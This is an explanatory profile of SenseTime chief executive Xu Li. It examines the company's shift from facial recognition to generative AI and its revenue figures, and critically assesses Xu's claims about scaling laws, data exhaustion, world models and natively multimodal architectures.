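# Xu Li on artificial general intelligence, scaling and SenseTime's turn to large models

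## Who is Xu Li, and how did SenseTime move from facial recognition to large models?

Xu Li (徐立) is a Chinese computer scientist and the co-founder, executive chairman and chief executive of SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed artificial intelligence company. He earned his doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and in 2014 he started the company with Tang Xiao'ou, a professor of computer vision there, and several other researchers. SenseTime became known for facial recognition, which it sold to phone makers, businesses and city governments. About four-fifths of its revenue now comes from what it calls generative AI, which covers large models, the applications that run on them and the computing that both need. A large model, or foundation model, is a neural network trained on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

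The US Commerce Department restricted exports to SenseTime in October 2019 over its alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and in December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. SenseTime rejected the accusations, postponed its share sale and listed on 30 December 2021.

### Cheap vision models, 2021 to 2022

Around the time of the listing, Xu's commercial argument was about the price of a model and had little to do with general intelligence. In the South China Morning Post's *SenseTime defied US sanction to raise capital in Hong Kong*, he said most people accept that AI is good for industry, "but the cost is too high". A company boss told that an AI system will pay for itself in 50 years, he said, "will prefer to use manpower".

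Vision software was expensive because each new job needed its own data, training and engineers. A model that spots a missing helmet on a building site can't find a crack in a rail. Many customers had needs too rare to justify the expense, which people in the industry call the "long tail". SenseTime built SenseCore, a shared base of data centres, training software and ready-made models, to address this. The company would pay for the base once, and each further model would cost less to make. In its December 2021 prospectus, SenseTime described this as "mass production" of AI models and presented the ability to do it cheaply as a major barrier to competitors.

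SenseTime accordingly counted models. It had put more than 34,000 into commercial use by the end of 2021 and 67,000 a year later, and it reported that each member of its research staff produced 9.35 of them in 2022. As late as its report on the first half of 2022, SenseTime was still describing its purpose as the mass production of models and the reduction of their cost. Over those six months it more than doubled SenseCore's computing power, from 1.17 to over 2.5 exaFLOPS. (One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second.)

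### The AGI strategy of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 28 March 2023, SenseTime (2023) published its 2022 results under a heading announcing the beginning of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Xu said, "we will focus on AGI as our core development strategy".

AGI usually means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Xu was using the term more loosely when he said that AGI had "made remarkable progress" in 2022, as if describing an existing industry. SenseTime often applies the term to any broadly capable large model. In practice, SenseTime's strategy was to train large models, sell access to them and rent out the machines. One of its stated priorities was multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video.

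Xu also recast the history of SenseTime's computing infrastructure, saying the company had "always been forward-looking" in developing large models and building high-performance computing for them. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2022* gives this some support. By the end of that year SenseCore had 27,000 GPUs, the chips on which developers train neural networks, and could use up to 4,000 of them on a single training job, far more than small vision models need. SenseTime had also built a vision model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and a language model with over 100 billion, and it could hardly have done all this in the few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. But it had been telling investors that SenseCore's purpose was to produce cheap specialised models. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the hardware was ready better than the suggestion that SenseTime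 had built it for AGI from the start.

The old business, meanwhile, was shrinking. SenseTime's revenue fell by 19% in 2022. Revenue from Smart City, which sold camera analysis to local governments, fell by almost half to RMB1,096.4 million, and Smart Business revenue fell by a quarter to RMB1,464.3 million. Smart Auto and Smart Life, which included phones, health care and generated content, grew, but from much smaller bases. City customers were also slow to pay. At the end of 2023, SenseTime's customers owed it RMB7.9 billion, and it had set aside RMB4.2 billion in case they didn't pay. Xu's public statements at the time were about opportunity, but falling revenue and late payments gave SenseTime reason to look for other customers, whatever its views on AGI.

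Two weeks after the results, at an event in Shanghai, SenseTime (2023) announced a strategy of "foundation models + large-scale computing" and released the first SenseNova models. They included a chatbot called SenseChat, an image generator, and tools for making digital presenters and three-dimensional scenes. Xu argued that the need for computing power would keep surging, because models would have exponentially more parameters and adding images and sound would increase the data. This was an early form of his views on scaling. "We have built the infrastructure for the AGI era with SenseCore," he said. SenseCore was the same cluster of 27,000 GPUs that the company had at the end of its year of mass-producing vision models.

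Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder and then chief scientist, made a more technical argument at the same event. He described a new way of doing research, in which researchers use reinforcement learning and human feedback to draw new abilities out of a powerful foundation model. Xu talked mainly about computing capacity, which SenseTime could sell immediately. It had opened SenseCore to outside clients during 2022, and eight of them were already using 7,000 of its GPUs to train their own large models.

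### New segments, then a smaller group

The shift was reflected in SenseTime's accounts in March 2024, when its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2023* replaced the company's four segments with three: Generative AI, Traditional AI and Smart Auto. Traditional AI covered everything non-generative that the company had sold to cities, businesses and device makers. Smart City's share of group revenue fell from about 30% to less than 10% within a year. In the results release from SenseTime (2024), Xu said Generative AI "has emerged as the core business segment" and attributed its growth mainly to demand for training and running large models. He said it made up over 35% of revenue, though the figure in the filing is 34.8%.

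When SenseTime created its generative AI segment, it restated 2022 to show RMB394.7 million of revenue there, although the first SenseNova models did not come out until April 2023. Smart Auto's 2022 revenue did not change in the restatement, so the generative AI revenue must have come from the other three old segments. A year earlier, SenseTime had disclosed that outside customers of SenseCore brought in more than 20% of Smart Business revenue, or at least RMB293 million. If the company moved all of that into the new segment, roughly three-quarters of the 2022 revenue it reclassified as generative AI came from letting others use its computers, software tools and ready-made models.

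SenseTime then reorganized the group, and by August 2025 it was working under a structure it calls "1+X" (zhangxinyue, 2025, *SenseTime Reports Strong H1 2025 Results*). The "1" is the core of large models, computing and computer vision, which stays in the listed company. The "X" stands for units that raise their own money from outside investors, in fields such as driving, health care, home robots, retail and chips. SenseTime compares the arrangement to a mothership and its smaller vessels.

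When SenseTime gives up control of one of these units, the unit's revenue leaves the group's accounts. That happened to the autonomous driving business in August 2025, about seventeen months after the company named Smart Auto as one of its three main segments. The workforce has also shrunk, from 4,531 at the end of 2023 to 2,668 in June 2026.

SenseTime's two-part formula of 2023 for its core business has since gained a third part. Its *Annual Report 2025* sets out a "three-in-one" strategy of computing infrastructure, large model research and large model applications. Each layer is meant to make the others cheaper or better. Engineers who train models know what a data centre has to do well, a well-tuned data centre lowers the cost of running the models, and the applications generate sales from both. The applications include Raccoon, an office assistant that by the company's count has served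 over 15 million individual users, and Seko, which writes and produces short video dramas.

In August 2026 SenseTime renamed the same three layers "one model system, one Token Factory, and one Agent Harness". Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model reads and produces, and an agent harness is the software that lets a model plan a task, call on other programs and complete the work. Xu said in the release from SenseTime (2026) that the infrastructure lowers the cost of each token while agents deliver finished tasks, and that together they let the company "move beyond pure price competition". The point about token costs is similar to the argument he made at the listing in 2021, when SenseTime wanted to be the cheapest producer of vision models. The point about agents is new. A customer who pays for a finished task has less reason to compare token prices.

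SenseCore has kept growing through every change of name. SenseTime put SenseCore's capacity at 12,000 petaFLOPS (12 exaFLOPS) in early 2024 and 48,000 in August 2026, the latter about 40 times the figure for the end of 2021. These figures measure the computing power the company operates, which may differ from what it owns.

### What the revenue figures contain

The table combines totals from the 2025 annual report with segment figures from the results filings, the latest of which is SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

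| Period | Total revenue (RMB million) | Generative AI revenue (RMB million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,700.3 | no figure | – |
| 2022 | 3,808.5 | 394.7 (restated) | 10.4% |
| 2023 | 3,405.8 | 1,183.7 | 34.8% |
| 2024 | 3,772.1 | 2,404.0 | 63.7% |
| 2025 | 5,014.6 | 3,629.5 | 72.4% |
| First half of 2026 | 2,910.9 | 2,327.2 | 79.9% |

SenseTime did not pass its 2021 revenue until 2025. All of the growth came from generative AI, since revenue from everything else the group sells fell from about RMB3.4 billion in 2022 to RMB1.4 billion in 2025, partly because some units were no longer included in its accounts. Generative AI's growth rate has roughly halved at each step, from 200% in 2023 to 103%, then 51%, then 28% in the first half of 2026. Generative AI revenue was almost the same in the second half of 2025 as in the first.

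The business also earns less on each sale than the old one did. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 66.8% in 2022 to 44.1% in 2023, which SenseTime blamed on hardware and data-centre costs. In the first half of 2026 the margin was 41.4%, and the group reported its first profit since listing, helped by rising prices of the AI companies it had invested in.

In 2024 SenseTime defined its generative AI segment as services for training, fine-tuning and running models, and added that it had begun to sell applications too. The segment's revenue can therefore come from a bank that buys a SenseNova assistant or from a start-up that rents GPUs to train a rival model. By August 2026 SenseTime was serving four outside developers of foundation models.

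The filings do not separate the two. SenseTime gives the generative AI total in management's discussion of the results, and the notes to the accounts contain no segment figures. The company says this is because its directors review the group's results as a whole. The notes to the 2025 accounts list "AIDC and cloud services" (AIDC is an AI data centre) as a separate source of revenue, next to software, integrated systems, hardware and research services, but give no amount for any of them.

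Delivered systems probably made up more of the generative AI segment's 2025 revenue than rented computing, judging by when SenseTime books its sales. It books subscriptions to its data centres gradually over the life of the contract, and most software, hardware and integrated systems all at once, when the customer accepts delivery. The whole group booked only RMB970.4 million of its 2025 revenue gradually. Even if all of that came from generative AI, at least RMB2.66 billion of the segment's RMB3.63 billion was booked at a single moment. However, it is unclear from the notes which way SenseTime books cloud services that it bills by use.

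The systems SenseTime delivers can contain a lot of equipment from other manufacturers. SenseTime reports most of its revenue gross, so when it supplies a complete system, the full price of the servers inside counts as revenue. Hardware and subcontractors cost the group RMB2,315.2 million in 2025, equal to 46% of its revenue. One unnamed customer accounted for 19% of sales that year.

The mix seems to have moved towards computing services in 2026. Depreciation and data-centre running costs rose from 12% of the cost of sales in the first half of 2025 to 31% a year later, while spending on hardware and subcontractors fell. SenseTime also began to publish "recurring revenue", meaning revenue from existing contracts that repeats over their term, which could include both Raccoon subscriptions and GPU cluster leases. Recurring revenue came to RMB1,144.7 million in the first half of 2026, more than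 double the figure a year earlier.

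## What has Xu Li said about scaling, and how has his view changed?

SenseTime rents computing power to developers who train large models, so its sales depend partly on whether more computing power keeps producing better models. The main evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are measured patterns in which a model's error falls predictably as its parameters, training data and computing power grow. Xu has spoken in favour of scaling since 2021, but in April 2025 he said that one version of it had "hit a wall".

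### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a paper containing the best-known early scaling laws for language models. It reported that some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and it advised developers with more computing power to use most of it for a larger model and relatively little for more text. A critique in Fortune (2025) traces much of the enthusiasm for scaling to this paper.

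Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because what a writer will write next is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training data. The paper's constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

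Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its size penalty is 0.083, its data penalty is 0.163, and its predicted loss is 1.937. With ten times the parameters and the same text, the size penalty would drop to 0.038 and the data penalty would stay at 0.163.

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Predicted loss (L) |
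|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.891 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.859 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 |

The tenfold larger model needs about ten times the computing power to train, and its loss is only 2.3% lower. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss no lower than 1.853 on the same text. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, refitted the formula in 2024 and got rather different constants, but the loss in this example still falls by about 0.045.

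Small differences in loss can matter a good deal, though. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.057 lower than that of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters but trained on about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on a broad test of academic knowledge. Because the two models took about the same computing power to train, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion.

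### From "machine's conjecture" to the "super moment"

Xu first made a public argument of this kind on 8 July 2021, at the opening of the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. According to SenseTime (2021), he introduced "Machine's Conjecture", the idea that machines make guesses about the world that lead scientists to discoveries. KrASIA's undated *SenseTime CEO extols power of AI to augment scientific discovery* almost certainly covers the same speech, since it describes a WAIC keynote on the same theme given on a Thursday, and 8 July 2021 was a Thursday.

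Xu said in it that general AI could take on previously unmanageable tasks by using large amounts of computing power instead of a fixed volume of labelled data. One example was fire emergencies, which are so rare that developers may never collect enough pictures of them to train an ordinary vision model. He also said machine prediction would help produce breakthroughs comparable to Newton's laws of motion.

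He launched SenseCore in the same speech, and said that in an era of the "universal model" the demand for computing power "will grow exponentially". The speech came sixteen months before ChatGPT, which gives some support to his later claim that SenseTime had been forward-looking. However, the benefit he promised customers in 2021 was still help with long-tail jobs.

In April 2023, Xu extended the forecast to the models themselves, saying, in a remark quoted by SenseTime, that the number of parameters "will increase exponentially". In both forecasts he was predicting how much computing the industry would want, without estimating how much a model would improve for a given increase in size, which is what a scaling law describes.

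He first tied SenseTime's research to the scaling law by name on 23 April 2024, at the launch of SenseNova 5.0. In SenseTime's *率先完成“云、端、边”全栈布局* (2024), a release in Chinese and English, he said the company "remains guided by the Scaling Law" as it develops a three-tier architecture of knowledge, reasoning and execution (KRE). The release doesn't define the tiers technically or explain how scaling affects each one.

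What Xu meant here by "the Scaling Law" affects how to judge his later remark. SCMP's *Chinese AI giant SenseTime suspends trading as shares surge more than 30%* gave its own explanation of the phrase, which was making a model larger by raising its parameter count. The unsigned part of SenseTime's release instead connects the law with data, and says the company was following it by looking for the best mix of training data and building a system to judge data quality. SenseTime had also trained the model partly on synthetic data, which is generated by other software. So by 2024 the company was already working on the third term of the formula as well as the second.

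Xu was more cautious at WAIC in July 2024. "We are still far from that truly industry-shaking 'super moment'," he said, as translated in Liu (2024), *SenseTime wants to create "Super Moment"*. His reason was that AI had not yet penetrated deeply into most industries or set off broad changes in society. This remark was about adoption and doesn't show that he doubted scaling, because a model can improve exactly as a scaling law predicts while few businesses find a use for it.

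### "Hit a wall"

Xu expressed doubt about scaling nine months later, on 10 April 2025, when SenseTime launched SenseNova V6. In *Chinese AI firm SenseTime bets on multimodal models*, which includes an interview with Xu from that day, Cao paraphrases him as saying that developers' early approach of following the scaling law by giving models ever more parameters had "hit a wall". Cao quotes his reason directly: "We've nearly exhausted all text data that can be collected from the internet."

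This statement is compatible with "guided by the Scaling Law", although it sounds like a reversal. Under the formula, gains shrink if developers keep adding parameters while the supply of text stays fixed, and Xu was complaining about this limit on data (D). His remedy was to add images, audio and video. He had already expected in 2023 that these would increase the amount of data.

Xu's forecast of April 2023 is harder to reconcile with his later view. He expected parameter numbers to grow exponentially, but two years later he described parameter expansion as a strategy that had run its course. He does not seem to have acknowledged the change. It also came late, because Hoffmann and colleagues had shown in March 2022, a year before his forecast, the weakness of enlarging models without enlarging their data.

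SenseTime's V6, launched in April 2025, had 600 billion parameters, several times as many as the language model of just over 100 billion that the company had at the end of 2022. The technology outlet ijiwei's report on the launch still listed exponential parameter growth among the pressures on training costs, but did not attribute this to Xu.

Xu's emphasis has also matched SenseTime's commercial interests. He stressed exponential demand for computing when the company was launching computing infrastructure, and the limits of text when text models had become a crowded market and SenseTime had a decade of experience with images. This doesn't make him wrong, but he has never given a number for any of these claims, such as a loss or an exponent, that would let an outsider check them against SenseTime's models.

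### The argument from data

Xu came closest to a quantitative case in his keynote at WAIC in July 2025, which SenseTime's *A Decade of AI Evolution* gives in full. He measured training data by the human labour needed to produce it. He said the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition by Geoffrey Hinton's team involved around 14 million labelled images, which one person would need about 10 years to label. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 750 billion tokens of text, which would take one person about 100,000 years to write. Xu called this "a thousandfold increase" and said language models are general because text is dense with knowledge.

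The arithmetic is wrong, since 100,000 divided by 10 is 10,000. The slip could have come from translation or transcription. Both inputs are also inaccurate. ImageNet, the picture collection Hinton's team used, holds about 14 million images, but the team's 2012 paper describes training on the competition subset of about 1.2 million. The GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), reports training on 300 billion tokens, drawn from a collection of roughly 500 billion.

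| | Xu's figure | Figure in the original paper | Labour at Xu's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images, 2012 | 14 million | about 1.2 million | about 10 months |
| GPT-3 training text | 750 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens | 40,000 years |
| Ratio of text to labels | "thousandfold" | – | about 47,000 |

The corrections strengthen his point. He assumes a reasonable rate for labelling, about eight images a minute over an eight-hour day, and a generous one for writing, about 20,000 tokens every day of the year. A slower writer would widen the gap.

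Even with better figures, the comparison would be weak, because hours of labour are a poor measure of what a model can learn. A label may take a few seconds to add, but the picture contains far more information than the label, and Xu counted only the label. He also said that text from the internet needs no labelling or post-processing. He was right about labelling, because the next word of the text serves as the label, but wrong about post-processing. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes.

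Xu then said that natural language data "is projected to run out by 2027 or 2028", because people write new material far more slowly than computing power grows. He named no source, but the dates fit a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. They put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, and estimated that developers would train on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers would reach that point sooner if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, as many do to make the models cheaper to run.

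His statement in April that the text was already "nearly exhausted" is harder to defend. That same month, Alibaba released its Qwen3 models, which it had trained on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. That is roughly an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate. Xu may have meant only high-quality text, which is scarcer, and Cao does refer to high-quality text when describing the problem in his article.

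### What he has said since, and the missing AGI date

Xu is still pursuing scaling laws. In SenseTime's (2026) release of its 2025 results, he said the company was "exploring a new 'Scaling Law' for multimodal intelligence", which would extend the idea to models trained on images and language together.

Xu's other recent remarks are mostly about how people will use AI. In his New Year's Eve speech on Chinese television at the end of 2025, published by SenseTime, he described AI as a long-term companion and talked mainly about education. At WAIC in July 2026 he said AI should strengthen people instead of replacing them, according to IT之家's *商汤科技董事长徐立：优秀的 AI 产品不应制造依赖，而是助力人类成长* (2026). He accepted, however, that some routine jobs would go. The following month, 澎湃新闻's *上半年首次盈利，商汤徐立：AI正经历从“模型智能”向“行动智能”的转变* (2026) reported his view that AI is moving from "model intelligence" to "action intelligence",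 which fits SenseTime's new emphasis on agents.

Xu made AGI his company's "core development strategy" in 2023, but he gives no date for its arrival in the launch statements of 2023 and 2024, the WAIC keynote of 2025, the New Year's Eve speech or the annual results release of March 2026. He also says little in them about how anyone would recognise AGI. He may have given a date elsewhere, for instance in answer to an analyst on a results call.

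### Did scaling hit a wall?

Some evidence supported Xu's view when he gave it. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, its largest model to that point, in February 2025. It was expensive to run, and on mathematics and science it trailed smaller models that reasoned at length before answering. Four days after Xu's interview, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

Those smaller models pointed to two kinds of scaling that the 2022 formula leaves out. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The other is longer reasoning, in which the model produces more tokens, and so uses more computing power, before it answers. Both can improve a model without adding parameters or new human-written text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, demonstrated this in January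 2025 with R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew longer during training.

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 six days after Xu's interview. The company had used about ten times as much computing for o3's reinforcement learning as for its predecessor's, and reported that performance was still rising. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

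Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text and other data, also kept producing gains. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited a large part of its improvement to better pre-training. That is difficult to reconcile with the idea that scaling had hit a wall. The investor Tunguz (2025) went further in *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage* and took the release as proof that the scaling laws were intact, but one product can't separate the effect of scale from that of better data and methods.

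Even parameter counts kept rising. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. This design is called a mixture of experts, and SenseTime had also adopted it for SenseNova 5.0. Kimi K2's total therefore isn't directly comparable with N in the formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to models that use all their parameters for every token.

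By August 2026 other Chinese commentators were describing a change in what developers scale. 钛媒体's *从数参数到算算力* (2026) reported that Tang Jie, the founder of the model developer Zhipu, argued that parameters only store knowledge and that the amount of computation determines intelligence. An opinion article published that month, *从通用人工智能到超级人工智能还有多远* (杨, 2026), described scaling as shifting on a large scale from pre-training to the computation models use while answering. 杨 also warned that brute-force computing may bring diminishing returns on open-ended scientific problems, and that errors can build up when models learn from synthetic data that nobody has checked against the real world.

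Xu was therefore right about a narrow point that researchers already knew, that adding parameters without adding text is a poor use of computing power. Even there, "wall" is too strong a word, since under the formula the gains shrink steadily but never reach zero. As a description of AI progress in general, the word was wrong, and SenseTime itself was acting as though progress would continue. On the day of the interview, it launched a reasoning model, V6 Reasoner, alongside V6. In November 2026 it released SenseNova Loop-9B-Preview, which has only 9 billion parameters. According to TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources 9-billion-parameter AI model that reuses layers for deeper processing* (2026), the model passes data through the same layers repeatedly, which increases the computation per answer without making the model larger.

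## Why does Xu Li think AGI needs vision and physical interaction?

In the second half of his July 2025 WAIC speech, Xu proposed using the physical world as another source of data to make up for the shortage of text.

In the transcript that SenseTime published, Xu says a machine's intelligence comes from whatever it learns from. Machines first learned from human labels, which produced narrow models, more than 10,000 of them on SenseTime's SenseFoundry platform. They then learned from text, which is running out. Xu said people acquire intelligence from birth by interacting with the world, before they have language, so he thinks "data generated through interaction with the real world can also produce intelligence".

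He then said that a robot has far too many possible actions to try them all physically, so developers train robots in simulators, but skills learned there often fail in the real world. Engineers call this the sim-to-real gap. To solve it, Xu proposed a world model, which learns how physical scenes change and can generate new ones for a machine to practise in.

The argument is good for robots and cars, but it doesn't show that AGI needs physical interaction. Xu says that interaction "can also" produce intelligence, which leaves room for other routes. Much of the intellectual work that AGI is meant to cover involves no physical skill. Days before Xu spoke, experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad without acting in the physical world.

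### The kitten carousel

Xu supported the argument with a 1963 experiment. As he described it, a rod connected two cats, one of which moved freely while the other was immobilised but saw the same things. He said the cat that could interact "learned much faster".

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the experiment with ten pairs of kittens. They raised most of the kittens in darkness for the first two or three months, then put each pair in a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness. Its movements turned a carousel that carried the other kitten in a gondola, so both saw roughly the same moving stripes. The passive kitten could move its head and legs, but its steps didn't change what it saw.

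Held and Hein tested whether the kittens could use sight to guide their bodies. The active kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The passive kittens did not stretch out their paws, and they chose the side with the drop about as often as the shallow side. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally.

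Xu's summary is therefore roughly right about the set-up but too broad about the result. The experiment is evidence that an animal needs to connect its own movements with changes in what it sees before it can steer by sight, and the same could well be true of a robot. But Held and Hein didn't measure reasoning or general intelligence. The passive kittens' quick recovery also suggests that a fairly short period of action can make up for a lot of passive watching. Much robot training already works this way, with a long stage of learning from recorded data and a shorter stage of practice.

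### KaiWu and simulated experience

During the speech Xu launched KaiWu, a world model that generates video from written descriptions. His main example was footage for developers of self-driving cars, who may need views from seven cameras at once. KaiWu generates all seven views of one imaginary scene. Xu said that a passing car stays in the right position across the views, and that details such as its license plate stay the same over time.

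Xu chose a "cut-in" scene, in which one car pushes into a gap in front of another. The car must be assertive enough to get in but not so aggressive that it causes a crash. He described two self-driving cars that both try to cut in and keep blocking each other. Such moments are rare and dangerous to record, so they are another case of the long-tail problem that he had illustrated in 2021 with the example of fires. A KaiWu user can specify the direction, timing and angle of the manoeuvre, then vary the weather, light, road and traffic.

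Xu acknowledged the failures of generated video, showing vehicles passing through one another at an intersection and a white car driving over a black one. He said that even the best models were slow and that their output could be as random as drawing a card. But he presented these as problems of the field and KaiWu as a way to overcome them. He gave no figures on how often KaiWu's own videos break the laws of physics or whether cars trained on them drive better.

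Seven camera views can be perfectly consistent with each other and still show an impossible collision. A cut-in also depends on how the other driver reacts. If the person writing the prompt decides what both cars do, the video may look real but teach a car little about human drivers.

A car that learns from ready-made KaiWu clips is like the passive kitten in the experiment. Xu's other demonstration was closer to the active kitten's experience, since KaiWu generated the seven views in response to steering, braking and throttle. Even then, a machine that practises in a world model can learn the model's errors, because the model only approximates physics. A Go program can improve by playing against itself because the rules of Go are exact. Xu was cautious here, and called whether AI could teach itself from generated data a question "well worth pursuing".

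SenseTime has since worked on the speed problem. In December 2025 it and its partners released Kairos, an open version of the world model with 4 billion parameters. In its 2025 annual report, SenseTime says that Kairos runs 72 times faster than Cosmos 2.5, Nvidia's equivalent, on the same type of chip.

SenseTime also launched a platform for robots, Wuneng, at the same 2025 conference. According to China Daily's *Chinese AI company SenseTime unveils embodied intelligence platform Wuneng* (2025), Xu said it should help robot makers achieve "real-world interaction". He showed a humanoid robot that presented slides about a historical drama, turned the pages and took questions. This mainly demonstrated language skills, and the robot was far from a machine that learns by exploring.

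### One network instead of two

Before interaction, Xu's plan is to combine vision and language in what he called "natively multimodal" systems. Most models that can read images are instead modular. A separately trained vision encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a small connecting part translates these into a form that a language model can use. The language model then writes the response.

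In *From Pixels to Words*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this design has advantages. Developers can improve each part separately and combine them as they like. But the encoder discards some of an image's information before the language model receives it, so fine detail can be lost, and fitting the parts together takes extra training. The paper, co-authored by SenseTime's chief scientist Lin Dahua, proposes a single network called NEO.

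NEO has no separate encoder. Two light layers turn each patch of 32 by 32 pixels into a token, and the image tokens pass through the same network as the words. Each patch can use information from every other patch in the image, while each word can use only what came before it. NEO also records each patch's vertical and horizontal position separately from its place in the sequence, so a long text doesn't distort the layout of an image. These additions make each layer about 10% larger.

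*SenseNova-U1* (2026) extends the design to producing images. Image generators usually work on a compressed version of a picture and expand it at the end, which can lose detail. U1 predicts the pixels directly. Its training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

L = λ₁ · L(understanding) + λ₂ · L(generation)

The first error measures how badly the model predicts the next word. For the second, the training software mixes a clean image x with random noise ε:

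z = t · x + (1 − t) · σ · ε

The model's input goes from pure noise at t = 0 to the clean image at t = 1. The model learns to predict x from the mixture of the two, and the second error measures how far this prediction would send it off course. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and moves towards its own predictions in steps. The noise strength σ grows with the square root of the number of patches, which keeps the task about equally hard at every size. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture has 1,024 patches, and one twice as wide and high has 4,096, so it gets twice the noise.

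| | Modular model | NEO | SenseNova U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How images enter | Separately trained vision encoder | Two light layers | Two light layers |
| Starting point | Trained encoder and trained language model | Trained language model (Qwen3) | Trained NEO model |
| Output | Usually text | Text | Text and images |

The designs are less "native" and "unified" than those words imply. NEO takes most of its layers from Qwen3, a language model Alibaba had already trained, so it did not learn words and images together from the beginning. U1 has separate weights for understanding and generation because, according to the paper, the two tasks would otherwise interfere with each other. Each set has 8.2 billion parameters in the smaller version, and the two sets exchange information as they process a sequence.

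SenseTime's use of "native" has also changed. It calls V6, from April 2025, China's first native multimodal general-purpose model. But V6.5, the version behind KaiWu when Xu gave his speech, still had a billion-parameter vision encoder.

### One tenth of the data, and a new scaling law

The chairman's statement in the 2025 annual report claims that the NEO architecture matches the best models of similar size with one-tenth of the training data and computing power.

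Diao and colleagues make a more careful claim in the paper, writing that NEO "approaches" leading modular models of comparable size. They trained it on about 390 million examples: 345 million captioned images, 40 million more varied examples and 4 million instructions. They used 128 GPUs, a tiny fraction of SenseCore's total.

The count of examples leaves out the text that Alibaba used to train Qwen3. This is reasonable if the question is how much data it takes to add vision, because a modular model can also start from Qwen3. However, NEO's training relied on modular models, the design it is meant to replace. InternVL2, a modular model, generated at least some of NEO's training captions, and the 40 million examples came from the training collection of an earlier InternVL. The saving therefore comes partly from other developers' work, and NEO's low data count doesn't mean that a model could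 learn to see from so little without such help.

Later papers have not fully reconciled the two claims. *From Pixels to Words* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, says its NEO-ov model "largely narrows the gap" with modular systems. *SenseNova-U1* says its models "rival" the best ones. By September 2026, *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) listed several encoder-free models from other developers, including Gemma4-12B, and said that such models had progressively narrowed the gap. The approach evidently works, but most of this wording stops short of claiming equal performance, let alone equal performance on a tenth of the data.

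The "Scaling Law" is less developed. In its March 2026 chairman's statement, SenseTime said that a model due in the second quarter would take the lead in "validating" a new law for architectures that unify understanding and generation. The company therefore still had to test the law, and it gave no formula or exponent. That model, U1, came out on schedule in May. Its paper reports "high data-scaling efficiency", meaning that results improve quickly as training data grows. This is useful evidence, but researchers normally fit a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues' to dozens or hundreds of training runs. The two released versions of U1 are too few for this, and they differ in design as well as size.

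Other researchers had already done this kind of work. Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta published scaling laws for models trained on mixed data in 2023. In 2025 Shukor and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained 457 multimodal models and found that those without a vision encoder performed no worse than those with one, and better at small sizes. These findings independently support Xu's expectation that native models will scale predictably. SenseTime's own scaling law was still a plan when the company's annual report announced it.

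### Does vision make a model better at reasoning?

Xu said in 2025 that after SenseTime added large amounts of image and text data and long chains of multimodal reasoning, the same model showed "significant improvements in text-based inference". If this holds up, vision would improve a model's reasoning in general, as well as letting it see.

He gave no scores, and his explanation weakens the claim. He credited the richness of the reasoning chains, but these contain a lot of written reasoning, which could have improved the model even without the pictures. A fair test would be to train two models on the same text with the same computing power, add images to only one, and compare them on problems that need no images.

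In August 2026 Lin Dahua described the opposite problem, that it is difficult to add vision without degrading a model's language and mathematics. The NEO paper he co-wrote explains that teaching a trained language model to process images changes the weights that store its knowledge of language, and that several earlier attempts had damaged that knowledge. Diao and colleagues therefore froze the language model's original weights during the first stage of training. They also kept text at about 30% of the training mix, which helps protect the model's language ability.

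Xu and Lin could both be right. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that different kinds of data compete for capacity in small models but can help each other in large enough ones. Only a controlled comparison can show whether SenseTime's models are large enough to benefit.

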